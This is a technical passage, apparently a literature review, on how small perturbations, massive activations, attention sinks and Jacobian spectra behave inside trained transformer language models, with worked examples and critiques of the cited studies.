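The spectral norm of a Jacobian is its largest singular value, the stretch in the most sensitive direction. Jaca and colleagues also compute an average over all directions:

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{1}{d}\lVert J\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $J$, and $\bar\lambda$ is the average factor by which $J$ changes the squared length of a nudge in a random direction. The spectral norm and $\bar\lambda$ can differ widely. A Jacobian that stretches one direction tenfold and erases the other 1,535 has a spectral norm of 10 but a $\bar\lambda$ of only 0.065, so it would greatly shrink a typical random nudge.

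Feed-forward blocks and normalisation act on each token separately, so their Jacobians are small enough to compute exactly. Attention couples all $N$ tokens, and for 1,000 tokens its Jacobian would have more than two trillion entries. Jaca and colleagues therefore estimated only its spectral norm, by power iteration. They started from a random change to the whole sequence, multiplied it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, and repeated this 50 times. Each round brings the change closer to the direction that attention stretches most.

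### Attention: new weights or the same weights?

A change to the input of an attention head affects the output in two ways. It alters the queries and keys, which shifts the attention weights, and it alters the values that the head averages. With $\tilde H$ for the table of normalised hidden states and $W_O$ for the matrix that carries the head's output back to the stream, the product rule gives

$$\delta O = \underbrace{(\delta A)\,\tilde H W_V W_O}_{\text{changed routing}} + \underbrace{A\,(\delta \tilde H)\,W_V W_O}_{\text{plain mixing}}$$

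Suppose a token gives weight $a$ to a value $v_1$ and $1-a$ to a value $v_2$. If the gap between the two scores changes by a small amount $\delta s$, the output moves by $a(1-a)\,\delta s\,(v_1-v_2)$. This effect is largest when the weights are equal. It is about 25 times smaller at $a=0.99$ and vanishes when one token takes all the weight. It also grows with the size of the inputs, since the scores are products of queries and keys. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary attention has no limit on amplification if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long. In practice, normalisation prevents unlimited amplification by fixing the length of these vectors.

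To see whether routing stays active, Jaca and colleagues measured how evenly attention spreads. They divided the entropy of each row of attention weights by the maximum the causal mask allows, so 0 means one token gets all the weight and 1 means all visible tokens get equal weight. The ratio varied between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers, so the model avoids entropy collapse, the extreme concentration of attention that *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* identifies as a cause of unstable training.

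The spectral norm of the full attention Jacobian was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly like $\sqrt N$ with the number of tokens $N$. Jaca and colleagues attribute the state-dependent part of this amplification entirely to changed routing. They argue that plain mixing can only average changes, because each row of the attention matrix $A$ is a set of weights that add up to one. Any stretching in the mixing term would have to come from the fixed matrix $W_VW_O$, whose norm was also above 1 at every layer.

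The argument is correct for one output token at a time, but the spectral norm measures the change in all tokens together. Suppose all $N$ tokens attend only to the first token, and $W_VW_O$ is the identity. If the first token's value changes by a vector of length 1, every output also changes by a vector of length 1, so the combined change has length $\sqrt N$, or 32 for a text of 1,024 tokens. This growth comes from attention copying the same change to every token, without any routing effect.

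Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove a version of this in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. When the input vectors are very long, each token attends to a single best match and the routing term vanishes. If one token then attracts a constant fraction of the others, mixing alone reaches a norm of order $\sqrt n$ for $n$ tokens. If all tokens are identical, the norm is 1, again with $V$ as the identity. The amplification from mixing therefore depends on the text through the attention weights. For masked attention with weights $A$ spread evenly over all earlier tokens, Hardy's inequality keeps the norm of $A$ below 2 however long the text is.

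Trained models often have an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention. The entropy measurement doesn't rule one out. If token 1,024 gives half its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy ratio is 0.6, in the middle of the measured range. If all 1,024 tokens give at least half their weight to the first one, the mixing matrix has a norm of at least 16.

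Growth like $\sqrt N$ is therefore poor evidence for nonlinear routing. The general bound in *How Smooth Is Attention?* makes the ambiguity explicit. For inputs of length at most $R$, the norm of unmasked attention is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert B\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n}$$

where $B$ is the matrix that turns pairs of hidden states into scores. The part with $B$ covers changed routing and the last $n$ covers mixing, and both allow growth like $\sqrt n$. A similar bound holds under a causal mask.

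The norm does not always grow like $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues measured attention layers on passages of *Alice in Wonderland* and news text, up to 100 tokens long. In BERT, the norm grew only about like $n^{1/4}$, although artificial inputs built to be sensitive did produce $\sqrt n$. In pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors after normalisation. Jaca and colleagues report only the combined norm for routing and mixing. One could separate the two effects by freezing the attention weights and repeating the power iteration.

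### How the feed-forward block responds

Each hidden unit $k$ of a SwiGLU block multiplies two numbers, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k)$ and $u_k$, where $g = W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h$ and $u = W_{\text{up}}\tilde h$. By the product rule, a small change in the input changes this unit by

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k)\,\delta u_k + u_k\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(g_k)\,\delta g_k$$

The activation function itself determines the response to $u_k$, and its slope, multiplied by $u_k$, determines the response to $g_k$. If $s$ and $r$ are the vectors with entries $s_k=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_k)$ and $r_k=u_k\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(g_k)$, the Jacobian of the whole block is

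$$J = W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{\text{up}} + \mathrm{diag}(r)\,W_{\text{gate}}\big]$$

When $u_k=3$ and $g_k=2$, a unit's output changes by 1.76 per unit of $u_k$ and by 3.27 per unit of $g_k$. If $g_k$ is −6 instead, both rates are below 0.04 in size, so the unit passes on almost none of a small change. The slope of SiLU always lies between about −0.1 and 1.1, but the Jacobian multiplies it by $u_k$. The bounded slope therefore does not limit the expansion, and larger intermediate values make a gated block more sensitive.

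An older, ungated block $W_2\,\phi(W_1\tilde h)$ with activation function $\phi$ has no such multiplication, and only the slope enters its Jacobian, $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi')\,W_1$. Jaca and colleagues use this simpler case to derive an estimate of $\bar\lambda$. Written out in full, $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is a sum over pairs of hidden units. They drop the terms that pair two different units, on the assumption that positive and negative terms cancel, and replace the size of each unit's weights by the average over units. With $m$ hidden units, this leaves

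$$\bar\lambda \approx \frac{\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2}{d\,m}\;\overline{\phi'^2}$$

where the bar denotes an average over hidden units. With ReLU, whose slope is either 0 or 1, that average is simply the fraction of units that are switched on. The slope of GELU, the activation in GPT-2, varies smoothly between about −0.13 and 1.13. Jaca and colleagues did not compare activation functions, so their results cannot show whether SwiGLU blocks in trained models amplify more than ReLU or GELU blocks.

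For SwiGLU, the same steps give one term for each path through the unit:

$$\bar\lambda \approx \frac{\lVert W_{\text{down}}\rVert_F^2}{d\,m}\Big[\lVert W_{\text{gate}}\rVert_F^2\;\overline{r^2} + \lVert W_{\text{up}}\rVert_F^2\;\overline{s^2}\Big]$$

This estimate followed the exact values closely across the layers of the DeepSeek model. It was furthest off in the second and third layers, where a few tokens with extreme responses raised the measured average. Its two assumptions were least accurate in the last few layers, though the fit remained good there. Besides the weights, the formula needs $\overline{r^2}$ and $\overline{s^2}$, which are measured by running the model on text, although Jaca and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic that needs only the weights.

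The exact Jacobians show that the block amplifies small changes in almost every layer. Its spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, $\bar\lambda$ was above 1 in all but the first few, and both increased toward the end of the network. Since $\bar\lambda$ averages over directions, even a small change in a random direction usually grows as it passes through the block.

### What normalisation removes

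Differentiating the RMSNorm formula $\sqrt d\,h/\lVert h\rVert$ gives its response to a small change $\delta$:

$$J_{\text{norm}}\,\delta = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(\delta - \frac{h\,(h\cdot\delta)}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

The term in brackets is $\delta$ without its component along $h$. A change along $h$ only makes the state longer or shorter, which normalisation cancels. The factor in front scales the rest.

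In four dimensions, $\sqrt d = 2$, so the state $(2,0,0,0)$ already has the length that normalisation produces. A sideways change of $(0,0.1,0,0)$ passes through unchanged, while a change of $(0.1,0,0,0)$, which only lengthens the state, disappears. If the state is $(20,0,0,0)$, the same sideways change comes out as $(0,0.01,0,0)$, ten times smaller. If the state is $(0.2,0,0,0)$, it comes out about ten times larger. Normalisation damps sideways changes only when the hidden state is longer than $\sqrt d$, and amplifies them when it is shorter.

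Jaca and colleagues compare normalisation to the folding in a chaotic system, which keeps paths in a bounded region while stretching drives them apart. The comparison fits the input of each block, which always has the same length, but not the residual stream, whose length is unbounded in a pre-norm model.

### What the residual connection preserves

A residual block adds its response to the original change. If $J_F$ is the Jacobian of normalisation and block together, the squared length of the new change is

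$$\lVert\delta + J_F\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert J_F\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,\delta\cdot J_F\delta$$

The change shrinks only if the last term is negative enough, which requires the block's response to point partly against the original change. A response at right angles to the original change makes the total change larger.

Jaca and colleagues measured the feed-forward block on inputs that were already normalised, which affects how to interpret the norms above 1. If the hidden state is ten times longer than $\sqrt d$, a block with a spectral norm of 5 responds to a change in the stream with a change at most half as long. Adding this response to the original change gives a total between 0.5 and 1.5 times as long as the original. A norm above 1 would indicate growth in a network without residual connections, but here the effect also depends on the length of the stream and the direction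 of the response.

The residual connection also carries forward the lengthwise change that normalisation removed from the block's input. Later blocks can respond to this change once the state's direction changes. Suppose the state $(2,0,0,0)$ changes by $(0.2,0,0,0)$, and the block adds $(0,2,0,0)$ with or without that change. The new state points along $(1,1,0,0)$, so half of the change's squared length is now sideways, and the next block will respond to that part.

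### A finite change across all the layers

Jaca and colleagues measured the combined effect by nudging the embedding of a single token in several directions and following the difference through the network. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. They suggest that the middle layers mix information from the context and the last layers finalize a prediction. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

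On the plateau, the size of the difference was proportional to $r^{0.993\pm0.007}$, where $r$ is the size of the initial nudge. This agrees with the exponent of 1 that a product of Jacobians predicts, where doubling the nudge doubles the difference, and so justifies using Jacobians for nudges of this size. The exponent doesn't measure how strongly the layers amplify, since a network that halved every nudge would also give an exponent of 1. For very small nudges, the difference levelled off at a minimum set by 16-bit rounding.

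The difference shrinks in the late layers even though the feed-forward Jacobians are largest in the last layers. If the difference is the plain distance between two unnormalised hidden states, the blocks must be adding responses that partly cancel it. Normalisation alone cannot explain the decline in that case, because the residual connection would preserve the distance.

Farid shows that multiplying the amplification of separate layers can greatly overstate the amplification of the whole stack. In two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, training made each layer stretch its most sensitive direction much more, even after allowing for the growth of the stream. But one layer's output rarely lined up with the next layer's most sensitive direction. In the trained Pythia-160M, multiplying the largest stretches of all 12 layers would give a factor in the tens of trillions, while the largest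 stretch of the whole stack was about 1,000. Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens, but rounding or averaging could not explain such a large gap.

### Order and chaos before training

The idea that a network balances amplification against damping comes from work on random weights. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) studied plain feed-forward networks and found an ordered regime, where two nearby inputs converge from layer to layer, and a chaotic regime, where they separate. The boundary between the regimes lies where the weight variance times the average squared slope of the activation function equals 1. This product plays the same role as the estimate of $\bar\lambda$ for an ungated block. The paper calls the separation "transient chaos" because a network has finitely many layers.

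*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to randomly initialised transformers with attention, feed-forward blocks, normalisation and residual connections. It too uses an equiangular model, which describes the tokens at each layer with only two numbers, the squared length $q$ of each token and the inner product $p$ between any two. When the tokens have nearly collapsed to a single vector, each layer multiplies the gap $1-p/q$ by $e^{\lambda_a}$, so nearby tokens merge if $\lambda_a$ is negative and separate if it is positive.

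Attention pulls the tokens together, and feed-forward blocks with large enough weights push them apart. For one choice of residual strength, the tokens collapsed onto a line if the scale of the feed-forward weights was below about 2. Above that, they settled at a fixed nonzero angle to each other. At the boundary they still converged, but the remaining gap shrank only roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The theory assumes attention in both directions, but simulations with a causal mask behaved similarly, though the tokens had a somewhat stronger tendency to separate.

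A second exponent, $\lambda_g$, measures whether the gradients used in training grow or shrink as they pass back through the layers. Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers to classify photographs of food, varying the residual strength and the initial weight scale. The test loss was lowest when both exponents were near zero at the start of training. Some networks with only $\lambda_a$ or only $\lambda_g$ near zero still trained badly.

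These results help explain why feed-forward blocks can prevent the collapse that attention-only models of clustering predict. But they describe layers at the start of training, and Farid's measurements show that training changes the layers a great deal. "Chaos" also means something different here, because Cowsik and colleagues follow the angle between different tokens of one text, whereas Jaca and colleagues compare two runs that differ by a small perturbation.

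### Normalising the whole state

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied trained networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly in the Post-LN design. Normalisation then does shrink the change that the network carries forward. They prove that the spectral norm of one step is at most

$$\frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{R}\,\big(1+\eta\,\lVert J_{\text{attn}}\rVert\big)$$

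where $\gamma$ is the learned scale of the normalisation, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is the smallest length of any token's state just before normalisation. The 1 in the brackets comes from the residual copy, and division by $R$ reduces it along with the attention response. In a pre-norm layer, the copy escapes this division.

In untrained attention, normalisation also kept the measured norm roughly constant as the number of tokens grew, although the bound allows it to rise like $\sqrt n$. The norm may have stayed steady because untrained attention with normalised inputs spreads its weight over many tokens and has no sinks.

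On Sudoku puzzles, the networks with high accuracy all had Lyapunov exponents close to zero, the largest being about +0.1 per step. At that rate, a change would grow about fivefold over the 16 steps used in training. Networks constrained to settle steadily toward a resting state had negative exponents and solved fewer puzzles. Tomihari and Karakida found similar exponents in image classification and language modelling. Their networks had no causal mask, feed-forward blocks or positional encoding, so these results are weak evidence that a model like DeepSeek's also has exponents near zero.

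## Why do a few tokens acquire very large activations?

In a pre-norm model, a residual stream vector with a large norm is hard to change in direction, and the next block responds less to a small change in it. A few tokens have extremely large norms because two or three coordinates of their hidden states jump in an early layer to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These coordinates, called massive activations, stay that large almost to the end of the network. They appear mostly on the first token of a text and sometimes on a full stop or line break. The same tokens tend to be attention sinks, regardless of the tokens' meaning.

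Sun and colleagues traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks, then trained models that have one without the other. They conclude that the two usually occur together because of pre-norm.

### One block adds the large values and another removes them

The table shows where the large values appear and disappear in three models. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks, and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks.

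| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer writes the large values into the residual stream. The feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer then adds values of about the same size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates, so the residual connection carries the values through almost unchanged.

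### How a feed-forward block produces them

Because a SwiGLU block multiplies two projections of its input, its output can grow with the square of the input. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. If the gate values are large and positive, SiLU returns them nearly unchanged, and coordinate $k$ of the output is approximately

$$F_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(a_i\cdot\tilde h)(b_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h$$

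Here $S_k$ is the symmetric part of $\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}a_i b_i^\top$. (The antisymmetric part always contributes zero.) A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors $s_j$ at right angles to one another, so the output is a weighted sum of squares:

$$\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

For the coordinates that become massive in Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than the rest. Since $\tilde h$ has length $\sqrt d$, this leaves

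$$F_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the trigger direction $s$. (The last line of the published derivation drops the squares and gives $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$.) With $d=4{,}096$ and $\lambda=1$, an input with a cosine of 0.9 to the trigger direction produces an output of about 3,300, while a random input produces about 1. The affected coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

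The derivation assumes that SiLU acts almost as the identity, but few models seem to meet this condition. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, compared the gate values before and after SiLU in six models. Only in Llama 2 7B was SiLU close to the identity, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the two sets of values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity was 0.23.

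They show that the output can grow quadratically without this assumption. If one input coordinate $x$ is very large, every gate value and every $W_{\text{up}}$ projection is roughly proportional to $x$. SiLU passes the positive gate values and suppresses the negative ones, so the surviving products grow like $x^2$. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 for the first token of one test sequence and at most about 1 for the other tokens. When Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

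However, their claim that this single coordinate controls massive activations is too strong. When they overwrote it in the first token, the token's share of attention in the next layer stayed near 0.89 for every value above −2.5, including values that are normal for other tokens. Only strongly negative values reduced the share, to about 0.46. So the rest of the first token's state must also help sustain the sink, which fits a trigger direction spread over many coordinates better than control by a single coordinate.

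The normalisation before the feed-forward block also contributes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that its learned scale factors in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B enlarge the first token's state much more than other tokens' states. The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference.

### Why it is usually the first token

Almost any token develops massive activations if it comes first in the sequence. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in first position and found massive activations for 99.65 percent of them in Llama 2 7B and 98.4 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

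Position matters more than meaning because the first token attends only to itself. An attention block therefore applies the same linear map to that token's normalised state in every text, and training can shape the map to turn nearly any first token toward the trigger direction. Full stops and line breaks can be turned toward it in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in several early heads.

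### How a massive activation becomes an attention sink

Normalisation turns these extreme states into nearly the same vector. Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, two of them 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. Its length is about 2,237, and RMSNorm rescales it to 64. The two large coordinates become 57 and 29, and the others shrink to about 0.03. Another state with the same two large values would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with this one, even if every other coordinate had the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the measured similarity between such tokens is close to 1.

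A head computes keys from the normalised states, so these tokens also have nearly identical keys, which vary along only one or two of 128 dimensions. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens match these keys better than other keys, so these tokens receive most of the attention regardless of the text. In other heads, the same tokens don't attract extra attention, because queries match ordinary keys at least as well.

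An attention sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when no earlier token is useful. The head's attention weights must still add up to one, but sink tokens usually have very short value vectors, so attending to them adds little to the output. If a head gives 90 percent of its weight to a sink whose value vector is near zero, its output is about a tenth of the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

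*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks limit mixing among the other tokens, which would slow the clustering that attention tends to cause. Similarly, Queipo-de-Llano et al. (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose that massive activations restrict mixing in the middle layers, after broad mixing in the early ones.

### Training models without one or the other

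To test whether a model needs either phenomenon, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, usually changing one design choice at a time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. They counted a head as having a sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

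| Change to the standard design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalise only queries and keys on the input side | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace RMSNorm with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate on attention that depends on the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
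| Split attention into 512 heads of size 8, not 32 of size 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Remove weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Normalising block outputs, which Karagodin and colleagues call Peri-LN, limits how much a single block can add to the residual stream. It reduced the largest activation sevenfold but left attention sinks almost unchanged. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't suppress the others as it does under RMSNorm. With DynamicTanh, massive activations nearly vanished, but sinks became more common. Models can evidently form sinks without massive activations, which are just a convenient way to do so under pre-norm with RMSNorm.

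The gate removed both sinks and massive activations without increasing the loss. It multiplies the attention output by factors computed from the current hidden state, so it can switch a head off directly. A gate with fixed factors left sinks in 42 percent of heads. This difference is good evidence that sinks substitute for a gate that responds to the text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also found that gating attention in Pythia-410M reduced sinks and massive activations together.

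Large activations don't require SwiGLU either. The largest activation was 3,369 with an ungated GELU block and 688 with purely linear feed-forward blocks, though in the linear case the values built up over several layers. The quadratic mechanism therefore explains the sudden jump better than it explains why large values arise at all.

A model can learn to do without massive activations, but removing them from a finished model is much more harmful. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped the three largest coordinates to zero or to their median throughout the network. In Llama 3 8B, average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, which use layer normalisation, the attention sinks survived. The loss still rose sharply in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while clamping three random coordinates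 added at most 0.18. Li used only eight texts, but an effect this large is unlikely to be a sampling accident.

### Do massive activations regulate gradients?

The need for a constant key doesn't explain why the values reach the thousands. If the two large coordinates in the example were 200 and 100, they would already hold 92 percent of the state's squared length. Making them larger would only slightly change what the next block reads.

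Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the explanation in training. Training works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each vector. If later token $t$ gives weight $a_{ts}$ to token $s$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

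where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. Suppose 2,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token. Any part that their gradients have in common then reaches the first token multiplied by 1,000. In pretrained models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

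A long hidden state weakens this gradient before it joins the residual stream. The same division by length that shrinks a small change on the way forward also applies on the way back:

$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert \le \frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert g_y\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{rms}(x)=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of the normalisation and $\gamma$ holds its learned scale factors. The example state has an rms of 35, so if the scale factors are all 1, at most 1/35 of the gradient passes through. Chen and colleagues suggest that massive activations grow because they protect the stream from the concentrated gradient.

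They tested this by weakening the gradient with another method, V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2+C)$, where $C$ is learned. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale weakens their gradients most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank, but sinks remained. A model with 1 billion parameters behaved similarly, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83, compared with 22.84 without V-scale.

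V-scale also changes the forward pass, and that change could have shrunk the massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used ordinary value vectors in the forward pass and applied the V-scale correction only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and many sinks remained. This is the best evidence for their account, because the model's forward pass was identical to that of a standard transformer with the same weights.

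### How they grow and consolidate during training

The gradient bound gives the size a state must reach to weaken a gradient by a given amount, but it does not explain what stops the state from growing further. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) suggest that the limit comes from weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When they removed weight decay near the peak in a 51-million-parameter model, the median activation size kept rising, whereas with weight decay it fell by 11 percent, even at a constant learning rate. Across runs, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak.

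Sun and colleagues likewise found that removing weight decay tripled their largest activation. But at the usual decay strength, the weights that write the massive activation kept growing while the activation declined, so decay does not simply shrink those weights. McClendon and colleagues could not explain this.

Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed had no top-three coordinate in common. In the standard run, the coordinates that ended up largest had been the largest since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the first token's squared length grew from 55 percent at step 16,000 to 99 percent at the end, mostly because the other coordinates shrank. It is still unknown why some coordinates stay large while others of equal size later collapse.

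### Where the accounts conflict

McClendon and colleagues provide evidence for one part of the gradient account. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient rose as the token's rms fell, and the product of the two stayed nearly constant. The largest coordinate mattered only through its contribution to the total length. This result is compatible with the quadratic mechanism, which explains how a block produces a large state but not why training favours one.

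Researchers disagree about what the large values are for. Sun and colleagues infer from their normalisation experiments that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys. The gradient-only experiment counts against this, because sinks persisted while the activations shrank. But another result from Sun and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the gradient account. When they computed the loss only at late positions, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13 percent while the largest activation grew tenfold. If massive activations respond to gradients that sinks concentrate, fewer sinks should have meant smaller activations.

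The sink count may be misleading because it comes from 64-token texts, whereas these models learned to predict only beyond position 1,024. They could have many more sinks in long texts. Measuring both sinks and gradients beyond position 1,024 would test the gradient account directly.

It is also unclear how much the sinks in Pythia-410M depend on massive activations. McClendon and colleagues removed the top three coordinates at training step 16,000, and attention to the sink fell by 0.08, far more than when they removed any one of them. Li clamped three coordinates in the finished model, and attention to the first token rose from 0.640 to 0.713. The sink may have come to depend on other parts of the network later in training, but we can't conclude this from the two results because the interventions also differed.

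## What do the Jacobian spectra of trained layers show?

A few directions can dominate a layer's response to small changes, much as a few enormous coordinates can dominate a hidden state. Jaca and colleagues measured this response, which the Jacobian describes, block by block. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for whole layers of three trained models, then multiplied them together. They conclude that training creates a bottleneck. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small change can start in any of 4,096 independent directions, but by the output nearly all of its effect lies along about seven. Their evidence for this is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the layers have learned to rotate information, or that a forward pass can carry only a few features.

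### Growth that eigenvalues miss

The brief growth that a non-normal matrix allows can be much larger than in the earlier example:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 10\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but applying it once to $(0,1)$ gives $(10, 0.5)$, which is about ten times as long. The second application gives $(10, 0.25)$, the third gives $(7.5, 0.125)$, and the length first falls below 1 at the eighth. The matrix stretches vectors along $(0,1)$ but turns them almost entirely into the direction $(1,0)$, where each further application halves them.

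Fernando and Guitchounts measure non-normality in two ways. Self-alignment compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions that result. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. The Henrici departure measures how much of the total stretching the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ leave unexplained:

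$$\delta(J)=\frac{\sqrt{\lVert J\rVert_F^2-\sum_i|\lambda_i|^2}}{\lVert J\rVert_F}$$

The Henrici departure is 0 for a normal matrix and close to 1 for a strongly non-normal one. It is above 0.99 for the example matrix. The matrix's self-alignment, computed with one direction instead of 64, is 0.01.

### From early layers to late layers

Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and computed every layer's Jacobian at the last token's hidden state. For OLMo, they did this at initialisation, at training step 471,000 and at the end of pretraining, about step 1.41 million.

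In Llama, self-alignment rises from 0.04 in layer 2 to about 0.70 in layer 29, while the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 to 0.47. The table gives the average self-alignment in each part of the network.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
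| Gemma 4 E4B, trained | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The late layers look nearly symmetric mainly because the residual connection adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity in Llama, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, and the norm of the remainder fell with depth from 0.963 to 0.518 of the full Jacobian's norm. They say this rules out the identity as the explanation for the late symmetry, but the numbers fit their other statement, that the identity progressively dominates.

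Growth of the residual stream could explain why the identity term comes to dominate the Jacobian. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found that the norms of hidden states in trained models grow roughly exponentially with depth. As the norm grows, a small change to the hidden state has less effect on the blocks' outputs, but the residual connection still copies the change in full.

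The untrained OLMo's Jacobians are nearly symmetric for a simpler reason. Its blocks add little to the residual stream, so the Jacobians stay close to the identity. Larger random weights would have moved them further from it, so this result depends on the scale of the initial weights as well as the architecture. Fernando and Guitchounts are therefore too quick to treat any property of the untrained network as architectural.

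A layer with a symmetric Jacobian can still scale some directions far more than others. In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is around a million in the early layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle ones, and between 100,000 and a million in the late ones. The late layers therefore leave many directions nearly unchanged but shrink a few almost to zero.

### Do the eigenvalues show rotation?

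About 98 percent of the eigenvalues are complex in every model and at every layer. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, and each pair describes a rotation within a plane combined with stretching or shrinking. Fernando and Guitchounts infer that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth.

A random matrix has just as many complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1993), in *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Matrix are Real?*, showed that an $n\times n$ matrix of independent, normally distributed real numbers has on average about

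$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}+\frac12$$

real eigenvalues. For $n=4{,}096$ that is about 52, so nearly 99 percent are complex. Adding the identity, as a residual connection does, shifts every eigenvalue by exactly 1 and leaves the number of real ones unchanged.

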